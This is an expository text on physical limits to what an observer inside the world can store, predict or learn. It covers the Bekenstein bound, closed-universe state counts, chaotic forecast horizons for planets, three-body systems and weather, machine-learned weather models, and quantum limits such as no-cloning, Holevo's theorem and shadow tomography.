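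*Relative entropy and the Bekenstein bound* (2008), by the physicist Horacio Casini, gives definitions that make the bound provable. In quantum field theory, even an empty region of space has entropy, because its fields fluctuate together with the fields outside. Casini defines S as the region's entropy minus the entropy it would have if it were empty. He replaces R times E with a quantity K, which in the simplest case adds up the energy in the region, giving more weight to energy further from the edge. In suitable units, the difference K − S is the relative entropy, which measures how well someone confined to the region could distinguish its actual state from empty space. Relative entropy is never negative, so S can never exceed K. *Relative Entropy and Holography* (2013) concludes that the bound rests only on quantum mechanics and special relativity, although Bekenstein found it by thinking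 about black holes.

Casini's version also answers an old objection that enough kinds of particle would exceed the limit. If a million kinds had the same mass, the choice of which one to put in a box could encode about 20 bits using the energy of a single particle, and more kinds would allow more bits. But empty space already has fluctuations of every kind. With enough kinds, someone confined to the region can no longer distinguish the added particle from these fluctuations, and the entropy levels off below the limit.

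With Casini's definition, however, S no longer clearly measures how much a memory can hold, and it can even be negative. In *What exactly does Bekenstein bound?*, Hayden and Wang (2023) therefore asked how much one person can communicate to another. In their model, Alice is at rest, has access to all of space, and sends a message by choosing which kind of particle to create. Bob is accelerating, so he has access to only part of space and perceives empty space as warm, which adds noise to the message.

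Hayden and Wang found that the bound limits how many ordinary bits and qubits Alice can send. A qubit is the quantum counterpart of a bit, and by Holevo's theorem a reader can get at most one ordinary bit out of each. The bound does not limit zero-bits, a weaker resource that lets Bob test whether Alice sent a particular state he has in mind, but does not let him recover an unknown state. The number of zero-bits Alice can send grows without limit as the number of kinds of particle increases, however strong the noise.

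Hayden and Wang proved that the bound does cover zero-bits when Alice, too, has only a limited region and limited energy to work with. An embedded agent is in this position because it both writes and reads its memory using its own limited space and energy, so the exception gives it no obvious way around the limit.

### A universe with one state

A closed universe is finite but has no boundary, like the surface of a globe with one more dimension. If the area of a region's boundary limits its number of states, a closed universe seems to be limited to one state, because zero area allows only zero entropy. More careful calculations have given the same answer.

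Harlow, Usatyuk and Zhao (2025), in *Quantum mechanics and observers for gravity in a closed universe*, review several of them. One uses a table M of the overlaps between states, where an overlap of 1 means that two states are the same and 0 means that a measurement could always tell them apart. For two perfectly distinguishable states, M has ones on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The diagonal adds up to 2, and squaring that gives 4, but M × M is just M again, so its diagonal adds up to only 2. If the two states are the same, every entry in M is 1 and every entry in M × M is 2, so both calculations give 4. For a table of any size, the two calculations agree for every power of M only if all the states are the same. Physicists can estimate the overlaps in a closed universe by adding up contributions from every possible shape of spacetime, and the two calculations then agree whatever states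 they start with.

Another argument uses a theory without gravity that is thought to be equivalent to a theory with gravity. In this argument, the overlap of two closed-universe states is the product of two numbers, one that depends only on the first state and one that depends only on the second. This happens when all the states are multiples of a single state.

A universe with one state can store log2 1, or zero, bits, which conflicts with everyday experience. Harlow and colleagues take the result to mean that nobody can observe a closed universe from outside. They propose describing it relative to an observer inside, whose interactions with the surroundings have left records. They keep a copy of these records separate from the rest of the universe in the calculation, which raises the number of states from one to roughly e^S, where S is the observer's entropy in units of *k*. The description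 is approximate, but for a human observer the errors are of order e^(−10^24). *The gravitational path integral from an observer's point of view* (2025) instead includes the observer in the sum over spacetimes, and finds that the number of states grows exponentially as gravity gets weaker.

The two proposals can give very different answers. *The Observer Paradigm in Semiclassical Gravity* (McBride, 2026) compares them in the same simplified theory of gravity. Suppose the observer's entropy is 10 bits and the contribution from gravity is 100 bits. The model of Harlow and colleagues gives the universe the smaller of these, 10 bits, while the other proposal adds them to get 110 bits. McBride objects that physicists have chosen the rules for observers, whereas a fundamental theory should not need such choices. Still, McBride is willing to accept descriptions with and without an observer side by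 side.

Other critics doubt that there is a problem to solve. *Towards a holographic description of closed universes* (2025) rejects another argument for a single state, which relies on a formula for the entropy of an outside system entangled with the universe, and gives an example in which the formula fails. It argues that ordinary physics should remain a good approximation. According to *The Baby Universe is Fine and the CFT Knows It* (2025), the universe only appears to have a single state when described by the equivalent theory without gravity, and this implies nothing about the physics inside. *It from Bit* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion by distinguishing two mathematical spaces that it argues others have confused. The one-state result applies to a space that encodes classical statistics, while an observer inside the universe uses another space with many states.

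The dispute is still open. *A Holographic Map from AdS3 to CFT2* (2026) again finds a single state for a closed universe without matter, although adding matter partly restores ordinary physics. Geng (2026), in *Closed Universe, Quantum Entanglement and Observers*, argues that the "observer" need not be a person, since an uneven distribution of galaxies can also serve as a reference for locating everything else. All these results come from simplified models. Astronomers do not know whether our universe is closed, and their measurements are consistent with flat space, which could go on forever.

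If the critics are right, the usual counts hold, and the whole still exceeds any brain by the same vast factor. If a closed universe has only one state, the counting argument fails, as it does under strong determinism, because there are no alternatives for a memory to distinguish. In the model proposed by Harlow and colleagues, the universe has no more distinguishable states than its observer, so the premise that the whole has more states than the part is false.

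This would not make it easier to hold a complete description in one's head. The observer's entropy includes every atom in the body, and a person can use only a tiny fraction of those states as memory. In this model, the universe has fewer states relative to a small observer than relative to a large one, but the small observer gains no capacity. A larger observer in the same universe could record differences that do not exist in the smaller one's description, and the smaller observer would still have no room for them.

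## How much precision does long-range prediction need?

A finite memory can store only finitely many digits of a position or a speed, so forecasts based on it start with an error even if every measurement is perfect. The faster that error grows, the sooner the forecasts stop being useful.

Uncertainty in a prediction sometimes grows slowly. In *Indeterminism, causality and information*, Del Santo (2020) retells the physicist Max Born's example of a particle that bounces back and forth in a box without losing speed. If its speed is uncertain by Δv, its position after time t is uncertain by tΔv. Suppose the box is one metre long and we know the speed to within a millimetre per second. After 1,000 seconds, or about 17 minutes, the particle could be anywhere in the box. Each further bit of precision halves Δv and doubles this time, so ten more bits extend the forecast to about 12 days.

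In a chaotic system, small errors double at roughly regular intervals. Ten more bits then extend the forecast by only ten of those intervals.

### What each extra bit buys

Suppose a point lies on a line between 0 and 1, and each step doubles its position and drops any whole-number part. In binary, this moves the digits one place to the left and drops the first, so 0.1011… becomes 0.011… and then 0.11…. The first digit shows which half of the line the point is in. Someone who has stored ten digits can therefore predict the correct half for the next nine steps but can only guess at the tenth. With an eleventh digit, they could predict one more step.

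The same reasoning applies to any system in which a small error δ grows to δe^(λt) after a time t. The number λ is the Lyapunov exponent, and 1/λ is the Lyapunov time, in which the error grows by a factor of about 2.7. If the largest error we can tolerate is Δ, the forecast fails at the time T when δe^(λT) = Δ. Taking logarithms gives the forecast horizon:

T = (1/λ) ln(Δ/δ)

Each extra bit of precision halves the initial error δ, which extends the horizon by (ln 2)/λ, the time an error takes to double. The horizon therefore grows only in proportion to the number of bits stored.

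Most systems can vary in many directions, and errors may grow in several of them at different rates. Each unstable direction needs its own extra bits, so extending the forecast by one unit of time takes (λ1 + λ2 + …)/ln 2 more bits, where the sum covers all the positive exponents. For a broad class of chaotic systems, this equals the entropy rate, which is the rate at which observations of limited precision reveal information that earlier ones did not contain. The doubling rule has an entropy rate of one bit per step, the same as tossing a fair coin.

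These memory requirements are small for a modern computer. A system with 100 unstable directions and a doubling time of one day would need 100 more bits for each further day of prediction, or 36,500 for a year. Obtaining correct values for those bits is harder, because storing more digits is useless if no measurement can supply them.

### The planets

Newton suspected that the planets' pulls on one another might eventually disrupt their orbits. In 1989 the astronomer Jacques Laskar calculated 200 million years of slow changes in the orbits and found that the orbits are chaotic. *The Long-Term Dynamical Evolution of Planetary Systems* (2013) reports that he found a Lyapunov time of 5 million years, and that an earlier calculation found one of 20 million years for Pluto. *Lyapunov exponents in fundamental models of nonlinear resonance* (2024) reports that later numerical results for the inner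 planets range from about 5 to 7 million years.

With a Lyapunov time of 5 million years, errors double every 3.5 million years. The Earth is 1.5 × 10^11 metres from the sun, and the natural logarithm of that number is 25.7. An error of one metre therefore grows to that distance in 25.7 × 5 million years, or about 130 million years.

| Error today | Bits per coordinate | Time to reach the Earth–Sun distance |
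|---|---|---|
| 1 metre | 37 | 130 million years |
| 1 millimetre | 47 | 160 million years |
| Width of an atom | 70 | 240 million years |
| Planck length | 153 | 530 million years |
| 10^-423 metres | 1,443 | 5 billion years |

The Planck length, about 1.6 × 10^-35 metres, is the scale at which physicists expect quantum theory and gravity to become inseparable, and many doubt that shorter distances mean anything. A forecast for the next 5 billion years would need a position specified to nearly 400 more decimal places than that. Those digits would fit into about 180 bytes of memory, but no instrument could measure them.

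The horizon of 130 million years is optimistic, because it assumes that everything else, including the masses of all the planets and asteroids, is exactly right. *Is the Solar System stable?* (Laskar, 2012) puts the limit of accurate prediction at a few tens of millions of years. Some of its figures for how fast the planets' orbits tilt and turn have fewer digits than those Joseph-Louis Lagrange published in the 1770s, because chaos slowly changes the rates themselves and further digits would be pointless.

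### Three black holes

Three bodies are enough for much faster chaos. If they start at rest, they fall towards one another and repeatedly swing past one another until one escapes, leaving the other two in orbit around each other. *Gargantuan chaotic gravitational three-body systems and their irreversibility to the Planck length* (Boekholt, Portegies Zwart and Valtonen, 2020) measured how much precision it takes to calculate such an encounter. Newton's laws work equally well backwards, so if all the velocities are reversed at the end, a perfect calculation brings the bodies back to where they started. Chaos magnifies rounding errors, so an imperfect calculation may not bring them back.

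Boekholt and colleagues tried this with 1,212 starting arrangements, and repeated the failures with greater and greater accuracy. At roughly the precision of ordinary scientific software, about half of the systems failed to return. The share f that failed at a numerical accuracy ε followed the rule

log10 f = 0.029 log10 ε + 0.15

Reducing the failures by a factor of ten therefore takes about 34 more decimal places. Some single calculations took a month.

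They then considered three black holes, each with the mass of a million suns, about one parsec (3.3 light-years) apart. A parsec is roughly 10^51 Planck lengths. Setting ε to 10^-51 gives f ≈ 0.05, so up to 5 per cent of these systems would need starting positions more precise than the Planck length. Storage is again not the obstacle, since 51 decimal places take only 170 bits per coordinate.

That figure applies to systems with no overall rotation. *Gargantuan chaotic gravitational three-body systems II* (Boekholt and Portegies Zwart, 2023) reports a share of about 30 per cent for rotating systems, partly because they last longer before one body escapes, which gives errors more time to grow. Boekholt and Portegies Zwart had expected rotation to reduce the chaos by keeping the bodies apart. For three grains of dust, the share was about 50 per cent, because an error the size of the Planck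 length does not have to grow as much in a small system.

Both papers call these systems fundamentally unpredictable, but their calculations don't establish this. The calculations use Newton's laws in continuous space, with no quantum effects. They show that differences smaller than the Planck length would change the outcome, but not that nature contains random differences of that size. *On the inherent self-excited macroscopic randomness of chaotic three-body system* (2014) assumes that positions are inherently random below the Planck length, but nobody has tested this.

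Ordinary disturbances would usually spoil the forecast sooner. Boekholt and Portegies Zwart estimate that the pull of other bodies in the universe usually disturbs the three bodies by more than a Planck length. But some arrangements are regular, meaning that a tiny shift in the starting point leaves the outcome much the same. *Isles of regularity in a sea of chaos* (2024) magnified a map of three-body outcomes until neighbouring starting points were only 1/320 of a Planck length apart, and still found regular regions among the chaotic ones.

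### Two weeks of weather

In 1963 the meteorologist Edward Lorenz published a three-variable model in which small errors grow exponentially. The horizon formula applies to it, so a forecaster could predict the model's state at any future date by starting with a small enough error.

Lorenz made a different claim in 1969, that confining the initial error to ever smaller eddies cannot extend a forecast indefinitely. The atmosphere contains motions of many sizes, from gusts to waves that circle the planet, and the small ones change fastest. An error in the smallest eddies soon ruins the forecast for them, then for slightly larger ones, and so on up to the largest motions. Suppose the last step takes seven days and each earlier step takes half as long as the one after it. The total is then 7 + 3.5 + 1.75 + … days, which stays below 14 however small the eddies in which the error starts.

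If this is right, the horizon stays finite however small the error, and adding memory extends the forecast much less than the formula suggests. A map of one layer of air needs four times as many points to show eddies half the size. Each time the forecaster quadruples the memory, the forecast gains only half as much time as it did from the previous increase.

Whether the sum is finite depends on how the wind's energy is spread over motions of different sizes. In the standard theory of turbulence, if the energy at wavenumber k (the number of waves in a given distance) falls as k^(-5/3), eddies half the size change about 1.6 times as fast, and the sum is finite. If it falls as k^(-3), eddies of every size change at about the same rate, and the sum grows without limit. Selz and Craig (2026), in *Can AI-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?*, note that the observed energy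 falls as k^(-3) at larger scales but as k^(-5/3) below about 400 km, so Lorenz's mechanism should operate among the smaller motions.

The two-week figure predates Lorenz's 1969 paper. Vonich and Hakim (2025), in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, trace it to a 1966 report by Jule Charney and colleagues, who found that errors doubled every five days in an early model of the global atmosphere. They add that Lorenz's 1969 model leaves out friction-like losses and the process by which temperature contrasts feed storms. It therefore illustrates the mechanism but is a poor guide to how many days ahead the weather can be predicted.

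Selz and Craig tested for a finite limit with ICON, a conventional model that solves the equations of air motion. They ran forecasts from slightly different starting states and measured how long the forecasts took to diverge by a chosen amount. The initial differences ranged from 100 per cent down to 0.1 per cent of the uncertainty in present-day weather analyses. As the differences shrank to 10 per cent, the horizon lengthened logarithmically, as the formula predicts. Below that, each reduction added less time, and the horizon levelled off at 12 to 13 days. In a more detailed version of ICON, the smallest differences, measured by wind variance, grew about 100,000-fold in the first 12 hours, mostly in areas of heavy rain.

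Better data would still let today's weather forecasts reach further ahead. But the evidence for the limit comes from models, because nobody can run the real atmosphere twice from almost the same state.

### Tests with machine-learned models

Neural networks trained on about 40 years of past weather now match or beat conventional models at forecasts of up to ten days. Vonich and Hakim used one of them, Google DeepMind's GraphCast, to challenge the two-week limit. For 732 dates and times in 2020, they compared GraphCast's forecast with the weather that followed, then adjusted the starting state step by step to reduce the error.

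The adjusted starting states reduced the error at ten days by 86 per cent on average. Vonich and Hakim also fitted a smaller set of 61 cases to 32 days of weather. Those forecasts remained useful by a common standard for 27.5 days and kept some skill for 33. Vonich and Hakim conclude that some starting states give successful forecasts far beyond two weeks, though they had to know the future weather to find them.

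However, a starting state that works for GraphCast may not be the atmosphere's true state. In a chaotic model, the last digits of the starting state determine the weather weeks later, so someone who already knows that weather can choose digits that produce it. The fitted starting states depended on such digits. With 32-bit numbers, which have about 24 significant bits, fitting to more than 14 days of weather brought little benefit because it required ever finer adjustments. The 32-day fits needed 64-bit numbers, which have 53 significant bits.

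Vonich and Hakim reply that each starting state contained only 1.6 per cent as many numbers as the weather it had to reproduce. On average, the adjustments also strengthened the circulation of air over the tropics, which balloon measurements suggest the original data understate. But applying this average adjustment alone reduced the error by only 1 to 2 per cent. When they gave the adjusted starting states to Pangu-Weather, another neural network, the error at four days fell by 21 per cent, compared with 62 per cent in GraphCast. Some of the improvement therefore comes from better starting data, but much of it probably comes from compensating for faults in GraphCast.

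These networks may also be unsuited to finding the limit. Selz and Craig repeated their ICON test with six of them. Pangu-Weather and Aurora showed no sign of a limit, and their horizons kept lengthening as the error shrank. GraphCast showed a limit of about 15 days, but its rapid early error growth came from rounding errors in the computer and was unrelated to rain. In two other networks, the rapid error growth disappeared when they ran on a different kind of processor.

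*Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade* (Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues, 2026) examined four newer models that produce a range of possible forecasts. In all four, the differences between forecasts spread from small scales to larger ones, as they should. At scales of about 400 km, the differences in three of the models started about as large as they could get, so they could not grow rapidly. The fourth, NeuralGCM-ENS, started with differences less than a tenth as large, but they did not grow quickly either.

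Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* that neural networks fail to reproduce the rapid growth of errors because their training data leave out small, fast motions. They trained networks on a toy atmosphere with 8 slow variables and 256 fast ones. A network trained on every variable at every time step reproduced the error growth. Another, trained only on the slow variables at longer intervals, didn't reproduce it but forecast those variables about seven times better, because it had learned the average effect of the fast variables without the errors they amplify.

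Pangu-Weather showed the same trade-off. It has versions that step forward by 24, 6, 3 or 1 hours at a time. As the step shrank from 24 hours to one, error growth became more like ICON's, but the length of the useful forecast fell from 9.3 days to 2.0. The one-hour version has to run 24 times for each day of forecast, so accumulated model errors may explain part of the decline.

A coarse-grained model can therefore forecast large-scale weather for longer than a more detailed one. But errors that grow slowly in such a model may grow quickly in the atmosphere. Small motions that the model leaves out could make two almost identical atmospheres diverge within two weeks.

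### Whether the digits exist

*Physics without Determinism* (Del Santo and Gisin, 2019) proposes that the digits a forecaster cannot obtain do not exist. Newton's laws determine a single future only if every position and speed has an exact value with infinitely many digits. The paper calls this assumption the principle of infinite precision and points out that no measurement could confirm it. Born had remarked that nobody could distinguish a length of π centimetres from one that matches π only to sufficiently many decimal places.

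Their argument for dropping the principle is about information. Almost every number on a continuous line has an endless sequence of digits that no finite program can produce, so it contains infinite information. If a finite volume can hold only finite information, a particle's position cannot be such a number.

One proposal replaces exact values with "finite-information quantities". The early binary digits of such a quantity are definite, while each later digit has only a propensity, a tendency to become 1 rather than 0. Suppose a position starts with the definite digits 0.1011, the fifth digit has a propensity of 0.3 to become 1, and all later digits are evenly balanced. The four definite digits contain four bits of information, the fifth contains about 0.12 bits, and the rest contain none. Under the doubling rule, the fifth digit moves into first place after four steps and determines which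 half of the line the point is in. Because that digit had no definite value at the start, the future is open even though the law is unchanged.

Del Santo and Gisin considered simpler replacements for the real numbers. Cutting every number off after a fixed number of digits would make physics depend on the choice of units. Allowing only fractions would leave the future determined and would rule out a perfect square with sides of length one, because its diagonal, √2, is not a fraction.

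Del Santo and Gisin also raise a serious difficulty with their own proposal. If a digit starts out indefinite, something must make it definite, and it must then stay the same whenever anyone measures it again. Digits cannot all become definite at one universal rate, because a chaotic system might need a thousand new definite digits at each step. If measurement makes them definite, Del Santo and Gisin have to explain what counts as a measurement, a problem familiar from quantum theory. They leave this difficulty unresolved, and they concede that experiments cannot distinguish their interpretation from the usual one.

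The argument from information can also be challenged. Storage capacity counts the states that a reader can tell apart, so digits that nobody can read store nothing, and a particle could have an exact position without exceeding any storage limit. The argument also uses the Bekenstein bound, which depends on Planck's constant. In a classical world that constant would be zero and the bound would be infinite. The bound therefore gives us more reason to doubt that classical physics describes our world exactly than to think that classical physics is indeterministic.

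The two interpretations have the same practical consequences for a predictor inside the world, since it cannot use the later digits whether they exist or not. But if Del Santo and Gisin are right, an intellect like the one Laplace imagined could know everything about the present and still be unable to calculate the future.

### What chaos leaves predictable

Someone who knows only ten digits of a point's position under the doubling rule cannot say where the point will be after ten steps. They can still predict that it will spend about half of the next million steps in each half of the line, and for almost every starting point they will be right to within about 0.1 percentage points.

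Chaos also does not change conserved quantities. When the error in the Earth's predicted position grows as large as the Earth–Sun distance, nobody can tell which side of the sun the Earth will be on, but its possible positions are still limited. *The Long-Term Dynamical Evolution of Planetary Systems* explains that total energy and angular momentum limit how far the orbits of the inner planets can wander. Without the giant planets, the inner planets could in principle remain stable forever. With the giant planets present, there is a remote possibility that the inner planets' orbits will cross within a few billion years. Laskar reports simulations in which planets collide or leave the solar system in less than 5 billion years. Astronomers cannot predict whether this will happen, but they can estimate its probability by running many simulations with slightly different starting conditions.

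Such estimates are useful only if inaccurate calculations still give the right statistics. Boekholt and colleagues checked this for their three-body systems by comparing calculations accurate to about 6 decimal places with others accurate to about 70. Individual systems often broke up at very different times in the two calculations, but the overall distributions of those times showed no statistically significant difference. Boekholt and Portegies Zwart add that the most chaotic systems tend to lose all trace of how they started, so their fate depends only on their total energy and angular momentum.

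Climate is the average behaviour of weather over many years, so it can be predictable even when the weather on a particular day is not. Nobody can forecast the temperature in Paris on a given afternoon next July, but July will almost certainly be warmer than January. Hassanzadeh and colleagues note that neural networks trained on coarse-grained simulations can closely reproduce the main climate statistics of the original detailed simulations. They also warn that simplified models with missing variables have failed to predict how a system's averages shift under an outside influence, which a forecast of climate change has to do.

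## What can an observer learn about a quantum state?

A part of the world with room for a complete description would still have to get the data. A measurement can in principle reveal everything about an object in the physics of Newton and Laplace, but in quantum theory even a single photon can be in a state that no measurement of it will reveal.

### A single qubit

A qubit is a quantum system with two perfectly distinguishable states, written |0⟩ and |1⟩. For a photon, these could be horizontal and vertical polarisation. The qubit can also be in a superposition

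a|0⟩ + b|1⟩

where the amplitudes a and b are complex numbers and |a|² + |b|² = 1. A measurement that asks "0 or 1?" gives 0 with probability |a|² and 1 with probability |b|². It leaves the qubit in whichever state it finds.

For example, a photon polarised at 30 degrees to the horizontal has a probability of cos² 30°, or three quarters, of being measured as horizontal. If it is, it becomes horizontal, so repeating the measurement gives the same answer, and no later measurement can reveal the original angle. The observer has gained one bit, which rules out only that the photon was exactly vertical before the measurement.

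Prior knowledge can help a great deal. An observer who knows that the angle is either 30 or 120 degrees can tilt the apparatus by 30 degrees and learn for certain which it is, because polarisations at right angles are perfectly distinguishable.

### Why nobody can copy an unknown state

An observer who could copy the photon a thousand times could measure all the copies, find about 750 of them horizontal, and work out the angle. The no-cloning theorem rules this out. Suppose a machine copies both |0⟩ and |1⟩ correctly onto a blank qubit. Quantum processes are linear, so what the machine does to a superposition follows from what it does to each component:

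a|0⟩ + b|1⟩ becomes a|00⟩ + b|11⟩

But two separate copies of the superposition would be

(a|0⟩ + b|1⟩)(a|0⟩ + b|1⟩) = a²|00⟩ + ab|01⟩ + ab|10⟩ + b²|11⟩

The two results match only if a or b is zero, so a machine that copies |0⟩ and |1⟩ cannot copy a superposition of them. Ordinary data can be copied because their states, like the two positions of a switch, are perfectly distinguishable.

Physicists usually credit the no-cloning theorem to 1982 papers by William Wootters and Wojciech Zurek and by Dennis Dieks. In *Twelve years before the quantum no-cloning theorem*, Ortigoso (2017) found a complete proof in a 1970 article by James Park. The 1982 papers were replies to Nick Herbert's proposal for signaling faster than light. In his scheme, one experimenter measures half of an entangled pair along one of two axes, and a distant partner makes many copies of the other half and measures them all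 along one axis. If all the results agree, the two axes were the same, and if the results split evenly, the axes were different. Asher Peres refereed Herbert's paper and knew it had to be wrong, but he recommended publishing it because he expected the search for the error to be fruitful.

The theorem allows anyone to prepare many qubits in a state they already know. It also allows a memory to swap states with an object. A memory of 50 qubits can take in any state of 50 other qubits exactly, but those qubits then no longer have it. A part of the world could therefore acquire an unknown state from its surroundings only by removing it from them, and it still could not read that state.

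### Fifty qubits

Two qubits have four amplitudes, one each for |00⟩, |01⟩, |10⟩ and |11⟩, and *n* qubits have 2^*n*. Describing a general state of 50 qubits therefore takes about 1.1 × 10^15 complex numbers, which would fill 18 million gigabytes at 16 bytes each. A general state of 300 qubits has about 2 × 10^90 amplitudes, more than the number of bits that Lloyd thought all the matter in the observable universe could hold.

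Yet nobody can read more than 50 bits from 50 qubits. This is Holevo's theorem, which the mathematician Alexander Holevo published in 1973. A related limit has a very short proof. Suppose Alice encodes one of M equally likely messages in *n* qubits, and Bob measures them to find out which. Quantum theory represents each of Bob's possible guesses by a matrix Eᵢ, and these matrices add up to the identity matrix, whose diagonal entries sum to 2^*n*. If Alice sends message *i*, Bob's chance of guessing it cannot exceed the sum of the diagonal entries of Eᵢ. Averaging over all the messages gives

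probability that Bob is right ≤ 2^*n*/M

If Alice encodes a 60-bit message in 50 qubits, Bob's chance of identifying it is at most 1 in 1,024. He would do as well if she sent him 50 of the bits directly and he guessed the other ten.

The limit of one bit per qubit measured holds even if Alice and Bob already share an entangled pair of qubits. Alice can then give Bob two bits by altering her qubit and sending it to him, but he has to measure both qubits to read the message.

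Thus 50 qubits can store 50 bits, the same as 50 switches, because capacity depends on how many states a reader can tell apart. The counting argument applies unchanged to quantum memories. Quantum theory adds a huge gap between the information needed to describe a system and the information anyone can get by examining it.

### Learning from many copies

Tomography reconstructs a state from measurements of many identically prepared systems. For one qubit, three probabilities determine the state. If the qubit is a photon's polarisation, these are the probabilities of finding it horizontal rather than vertical, along one diagonal rather than the other, and clockwise rather than anticlockwise. Measuring 10,000 photons in each of these ways gives each probability to within about half a percentage point.

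The number of copies needed rises steeply with the number of qubits, *n*. *Pretty good shadow tomography* (2026) gives it as roughly *d*²/ε², where *d* is 2^*n* and ε is the permitted error. For 50 qubits and an error of 0.1, that is about 10^32 copies. Measuring them all at a billion per second would take about 300,000 times the age of the universe.

Experimenters can make many copies of a state by repeating the same preparation, but there is only one copy of the world. Astronomers can average over many similar regions of the sky to learn what is typical of them, but this does not reveal the state of the whole.

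An observer with a single copy of a quantum state can test a guess about it. For any state, there is in principle a measurement that is certain to give the result "yes" if the system is in that state, and that leaves the state undisturbed. Passing the test is only weak evidence, since a photon polarised at 30 degrees to the horizontal passes a test for horizontal polarisation three times out of four. Someone who proposed a short recipe for the quantum state of the universe, as Tegmark did, could therefore have the right description without having worked it out from measurements. But no observer inside the universe could carry out the full test, because Breuer's theorem implies that observers cannot measure all the correlations between themselves and the rest of the universe.

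An observer who wants only certain predictions can manage with far fewer copies. In shadow tomography, the observer has a list of M yes-or-no measurements and wants to know the probability of "yes" for each, without reconstructing the state. Aaronson (2017), in *Shadow Tomography of Quantum States*, proved that the number of copies needed grows only in proportion to *n* and to a power of the logarithm of M. For 50 qubits, 10^15 measurements and an error of 0.1, the formulas give these rough figures, leaving out constant factors:

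| Method | Copies |
|---|---|
| Reconstruct the whole state | 10^32 |
| Use fresh copies for each measurement | 4 × 10^18 |
| Shadow tomography | 10^12 |

With only 1,000 measurements on the list, the same formulas favour using fresh copies for each.

Aaronson's procedure starts with a description of the state that treats all possibilities alike. It repeatedly looks for a measurement on the list for which the description gives a clearly wrong probability, and corrects the description to fit. Each correction rules out a good share of the remaining possibilities, so the number of corrections depends mainly on *n*, not on the length of the list. The procedure can find the errors without using up the copies because a measurement hardly disturbs a system if its result is almost certain.

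Shadow tomography resembles the strategy of an agent that stores only what it will need for its decisions. In both cases, a modest amount of information can answer many questions, provided that somebody has specified them. Shadow tomography reduces the number of copies needed, but *A survey on the complexity of learning quantum states* (2023) points out that the running time still grows exponentially with *n*. According to *Predicting Many Properties of a Quantum System from Very Few Measurements* (2020), a later version by Aaronson and Guy Rothblum needs exponentially large circuits that act on all the copies at once. Shadow tomography also doesn't help with a system that exists only once.

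### Spekkens's toy theory

Some physicists suspect that limits like these have a simpler source than quantum theory. *In defense of the epistemic view of quantum states* (Spekkens, 2008) describes a toy world with one restriction: an observer can have at most half the information needed to identify a system's state. The simplest system is in one of four states, 1, 2, 3 or 4. Two yes-or-no questions, such as "Is it 1 or 2?" and "Is it 1 or 3?", would identify the state, but an observer can know the answer to only one. There are six such states of knowledge ("1 or 2", "3 or 4" and so on), and they behave much like six standard states of a qubit.

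Suppose an observer knows that the system is in state 1 or 2, then measures whether it is in 1 or 3 and finds that it is. The system must have been in state 1 before the measurement. To keep the observer from knowing the current state exactly, the measurement has to disturb the system, swapping states 1 and 3 half the time. Afterwards the observer knows only that the system is in 1 or 3, and the earlier answer, "1 or 2", may no longer be true.

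Perfect copying is also impossible. A blank system, which will receive the copy, starts in 1 or 2. If the original is in 1 or 2, the pair has four possible joint states, and if the original is in 1 or 3, it also has four. The two cases share two joint states, in which the original is in 1 and the blank is in 1 or 2. After perfect copying, each system would be in 1 or 2 in the first case and in 1 or 3 in the second, so the cases would share only the joint state in which both systems are in 1. A reversible process sends different joint states to different joint states, so it cannot reduce two shared states to one.

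Fifty of these systems have 100 bits of state, of which an observer can know 50. An observer can also read at most 50 bits from 50 qubits, but describing their quantum state takes about 10^15 amplitudes. The toy theory also has versions of interference, entanglement and teleportation. But it cannot reproduce the correlations found in Bell tests or the Kochen–Specker theorem, which shows that the results of quantum measurements cannot in general be fixed in advance regardless of what else someone measures at the same time. Spekkens presents the theory as an argument by analogy, not as a rival to quantum theory.

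### Deriving the limit from the laws

Spekkens assumes the restriction on knowledge. *Is the quantum state real?* (2014) suggests that the restriction could arise because observers lack fine control over systems. Fankhauser, Gonda and De les Coves (2024), in *Epistemic Horizons From Deterministic Laws*, derive it for a deterministic world of classical particles, where observers are also made of particles. They assume that an observer can read its own position but not its momentum.

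Suppose an object has position *x* and momentum *p*, and the observer's pointer has position X and momentum P. To measure the object's position, the two interact so that

X becomes X + *x*, and *p* becomes *p* − P

while *x* and P stay the same. If the pointer starts at zero and the object is at 3, the pointer ends at 3, which is correct. But if the object's momentum was 5 and the pointer's was 2, the object's momentum is now 3. The observer cannot correct for this change without knowing P. Another pointer could measure P, but that would disturb the first pointer's position by an amount that depends on the second pointer's unknown momentum, and so on without end.

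Fankhauser and colleagues proved that an observer can learn two quantities together only if their Poisson bracket is zero. The Poisson bracket is a number that classical mechanics assigns to pairs of quantities, and it is not zero for the position and momentum of the same particle. It is zero for the distance between two particles and their total momentum, so an observer can learn both. The resulting states of knowledge are exactly the ones that Spekkens's theory allows.

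The limit has an exception. If one pointer measures the object's momentum and another then measures its position, the observer knows exactly what state the object was in between the two measurements. But the first measurement changed the position by an unknown amount, and the second did the same to the momentum, so the observer knows neither the original state nor the present one.

Fankhauser and colleagues expected that observers with access to their own complete state would escape the limit. In later work, the same team (Gonda and colleagues) found that this is only partly true. Such an observer can learn an object's exact state by swapping states with it, which erases that state from the object. But if the measurement must give the same result when repeated, the observer escapes the limit only if the apparatus starts in an exactly known state.

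The derivation therefore needs a reason why no apparatus starts in an exactly known state, and classical mechanics does not provide one. Svozil (2016), in *Reflexive measurements, self-inspection and self-representation*, notes that a classical experimenter could make the disturbance as small as they liked by using a very light apparatus on a very heavy object. In quantum theory, the apparatus and the object must exchange at least one quantum, so the disturbance has a minimum size. The toy models show that a limit on knowledge can exist in a deterministic world, but they do not explain why ours has one.

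### Knowledge inside the universe

Wolpert (2017), in *Constraints on physical reality arising from a formalization of knowledge*, assumes no particular physics. He starts with the set of all histories that the laws of some universe allow. An observer is a device that, in each history, is set up with a question and ends with the answer "yes" or "no". The device can infer a quantity, such as the colour of the sky at noon, if for every possible value some set-up guarantees a correct answer to "Does it have this value?" The definition covers observation, memory and control as well as prediction.

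To know that the sky is blue, the device must also answer "yes" when asked whether it is blue and "no" when asked whether it is any other colour. A rock on the moon therefore doesn't know whether it is in sunlight, even though its temperature depends on this, because it answers no questions. This requirement also avoids a defect of standard theories of knowledge, in which anyone who knows the product of two huge primes automatically knows the primes.

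Wolpert's main results extend his diagonal argument about prediction. For every device, there is some quantity it can never infer. And if two devices, Alice and Bob, can be set up independently, at least one can never infer the other's answer. Suppose Bob is asked whether Alice's answer is "yes", and Alice is asked whether Bob's answer is "no". Bob is right only if their answers are the same, and Alice is right only if they are different, so they can't both be right.

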